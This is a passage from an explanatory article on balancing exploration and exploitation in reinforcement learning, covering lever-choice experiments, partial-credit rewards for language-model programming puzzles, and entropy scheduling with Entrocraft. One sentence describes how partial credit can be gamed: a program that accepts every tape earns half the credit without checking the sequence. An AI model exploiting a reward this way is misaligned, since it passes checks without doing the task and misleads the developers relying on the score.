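| Choosing between levers 100 times | 127.7 | 56.1 | 5.2 |
| Dark rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | −5.5 |
| Mazes with treasures and traps | 0.47 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

One safe lever always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged 0, but some of them were better than the safe one. In four of five training runs, the system trained on total reward learned to pull only the safe lever. When the safe lever gave no reward, the same kind of system explored and did well.

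Two standard formulas for mixing exploration and exploitation scored 116.8 and 123.3 on the levers, so mixing itself worked well on this task. The difficulty was learning to mix from total reward alone.

First-Explore switches from exploring to performing only after a set number of attempts, even if the system finds an excellent option on its first try. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to decide when to stop exploring. They also warn that the exploring policy does not avoid penalties. A robot cook trying out recipes could endanger people even if its designer had penalised endangering them.

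### Partial credit before pass or fail

Developers sometimes need to change a language model's reward during training because the final reward gives the model nothing to learn from at first. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this using puzzles from a video game, rewritten in a new programming language. In one set, the model had to write a program that accepted a robot only if its coloured tape contained a certain sequence. A model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of these puzzles and solved none.

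The researchers tried three ways of training it:

- With a pass-or-fail reward from the start, the model learned nothing.
- With partial credit for each test a program passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test.
- With partial credit first and the pass-or-fail reward afterwards, fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed every test for about 450 more steps. The rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

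Each training step used 768 programs, so a success rate just under 1 percent would give the model about seven successes per step to reinforce. After training, the model solved all the test puzzles of this type. This is good evidence that a pass-or-fail reward can lead a model to a method it had almost never used, once another reward has made the first successes possible.

Partial credit is closer to a do-your-best goal than to a learning goal, because it rewards better results rather than new knowledge. It can also be misleading. For example, if a program should accept half of the test tapes, one that accepts every tape earns half the credit without checking for the sequence.

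Practice on related puzzles also worked, but the choice of puzzles mattered. The model mastered the final set after practising on puzzles about finding patterns, but not after practising on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers. On a harder set, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

### Lowering entropy on a schedule

Developers can also shift gradually from exploration to exploitation without changing the reward. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Entrocraft, which keeps a model's entropy within a chosen range. If entropy is too low, Entrocraft leaves the better-than-average answers out of the next update, so the model learns only from its worse answers. This tends to make its choices more varied. If entropy is too high, Entrocraft leaves out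 the worse answers instead.

The researchers compared a fixed entropy target of 0.5 with two schedules that gradually lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2. With the fixed target, training became unstable after 200,000 samples and performance fell. They attribute this to a shortage of wrong answers late in training, so each attempt to raise entropy relied on very few of them. Both schedules remained stable, and the linear one worked slightly better than the curved one.

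The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME-25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' methods for limiting the loss of entropy, has no schedule.

| Training method | After 100,000 samples | After 400,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 10.9% | 15.0% |
| GRPO with Entrocraft | 13.1% | 16.2% |

Clip-Cov achieved most of Entrocraft's gain over GRPO by the end, so the schedule may account for only a small part of Entrocraft's advantage. AIME-25 also has just 30 problems, and the final difference between Entrocraft and plain GRPO is about two of them. The schedules ended at a much lower entropy than the fixed target, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gradual decline or the lower final entropy made training more stable.

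### What should trigger the switch?

| Signal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time or number of attempts | Some learners need more exploration than others |
| Success rate | It can stay near zero until shortly before a breakthrough, or rise while a better method remains undiscovered |
| Learning progress | It can stop because the learner has finished or because it is stuck |
| Entropy | It can fall because the policy has settled on a poor method |

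The simplest signal for when to switch is elapsed time, which First-Explore, reward-free exploration and Entrocraft's schedules all use. It works best when designers can test different lengths for the learning phase on many similar tasks, as Norman and Clune did, but a manager training one employee for a new job can't run such tests.

The programming puzzles show how hard the other signals are to interpret. A developer watching the success rate might have given up during the 450 steps before the breakthrough. Partial credit levelled off both on the puzzles the model later mastered and on the harder ones it never solved, so a developer could not tell from the plateau whether the model was ready for the pass-or-fail reward.

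A more direct test is to let the learner try for a good result and see whether its latest exploration helped. First-Explore already does this during training. A designer could extend this by ending exploration after several such trials in a row bring no improvement, but a learner that needs a long series of discoveries might then stop too early.

Training that keeps mixing exploration and exploitation doesn't require finding the right moment to switch. Both the students with a specific learning goal and a vague performance goal and the two formulas for choosing levers did well this way. The proportions can change over time, since the best mixing strategy for two options tries the worse one less and less often as learning continues.

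Exploring at a constant rate makes more sense when the environment can change, as the phone market did after deregulation. A learner that has committed to one option can't notice when another becomes better, but one that still tries other options in 1 percent of its choices has a chance to.
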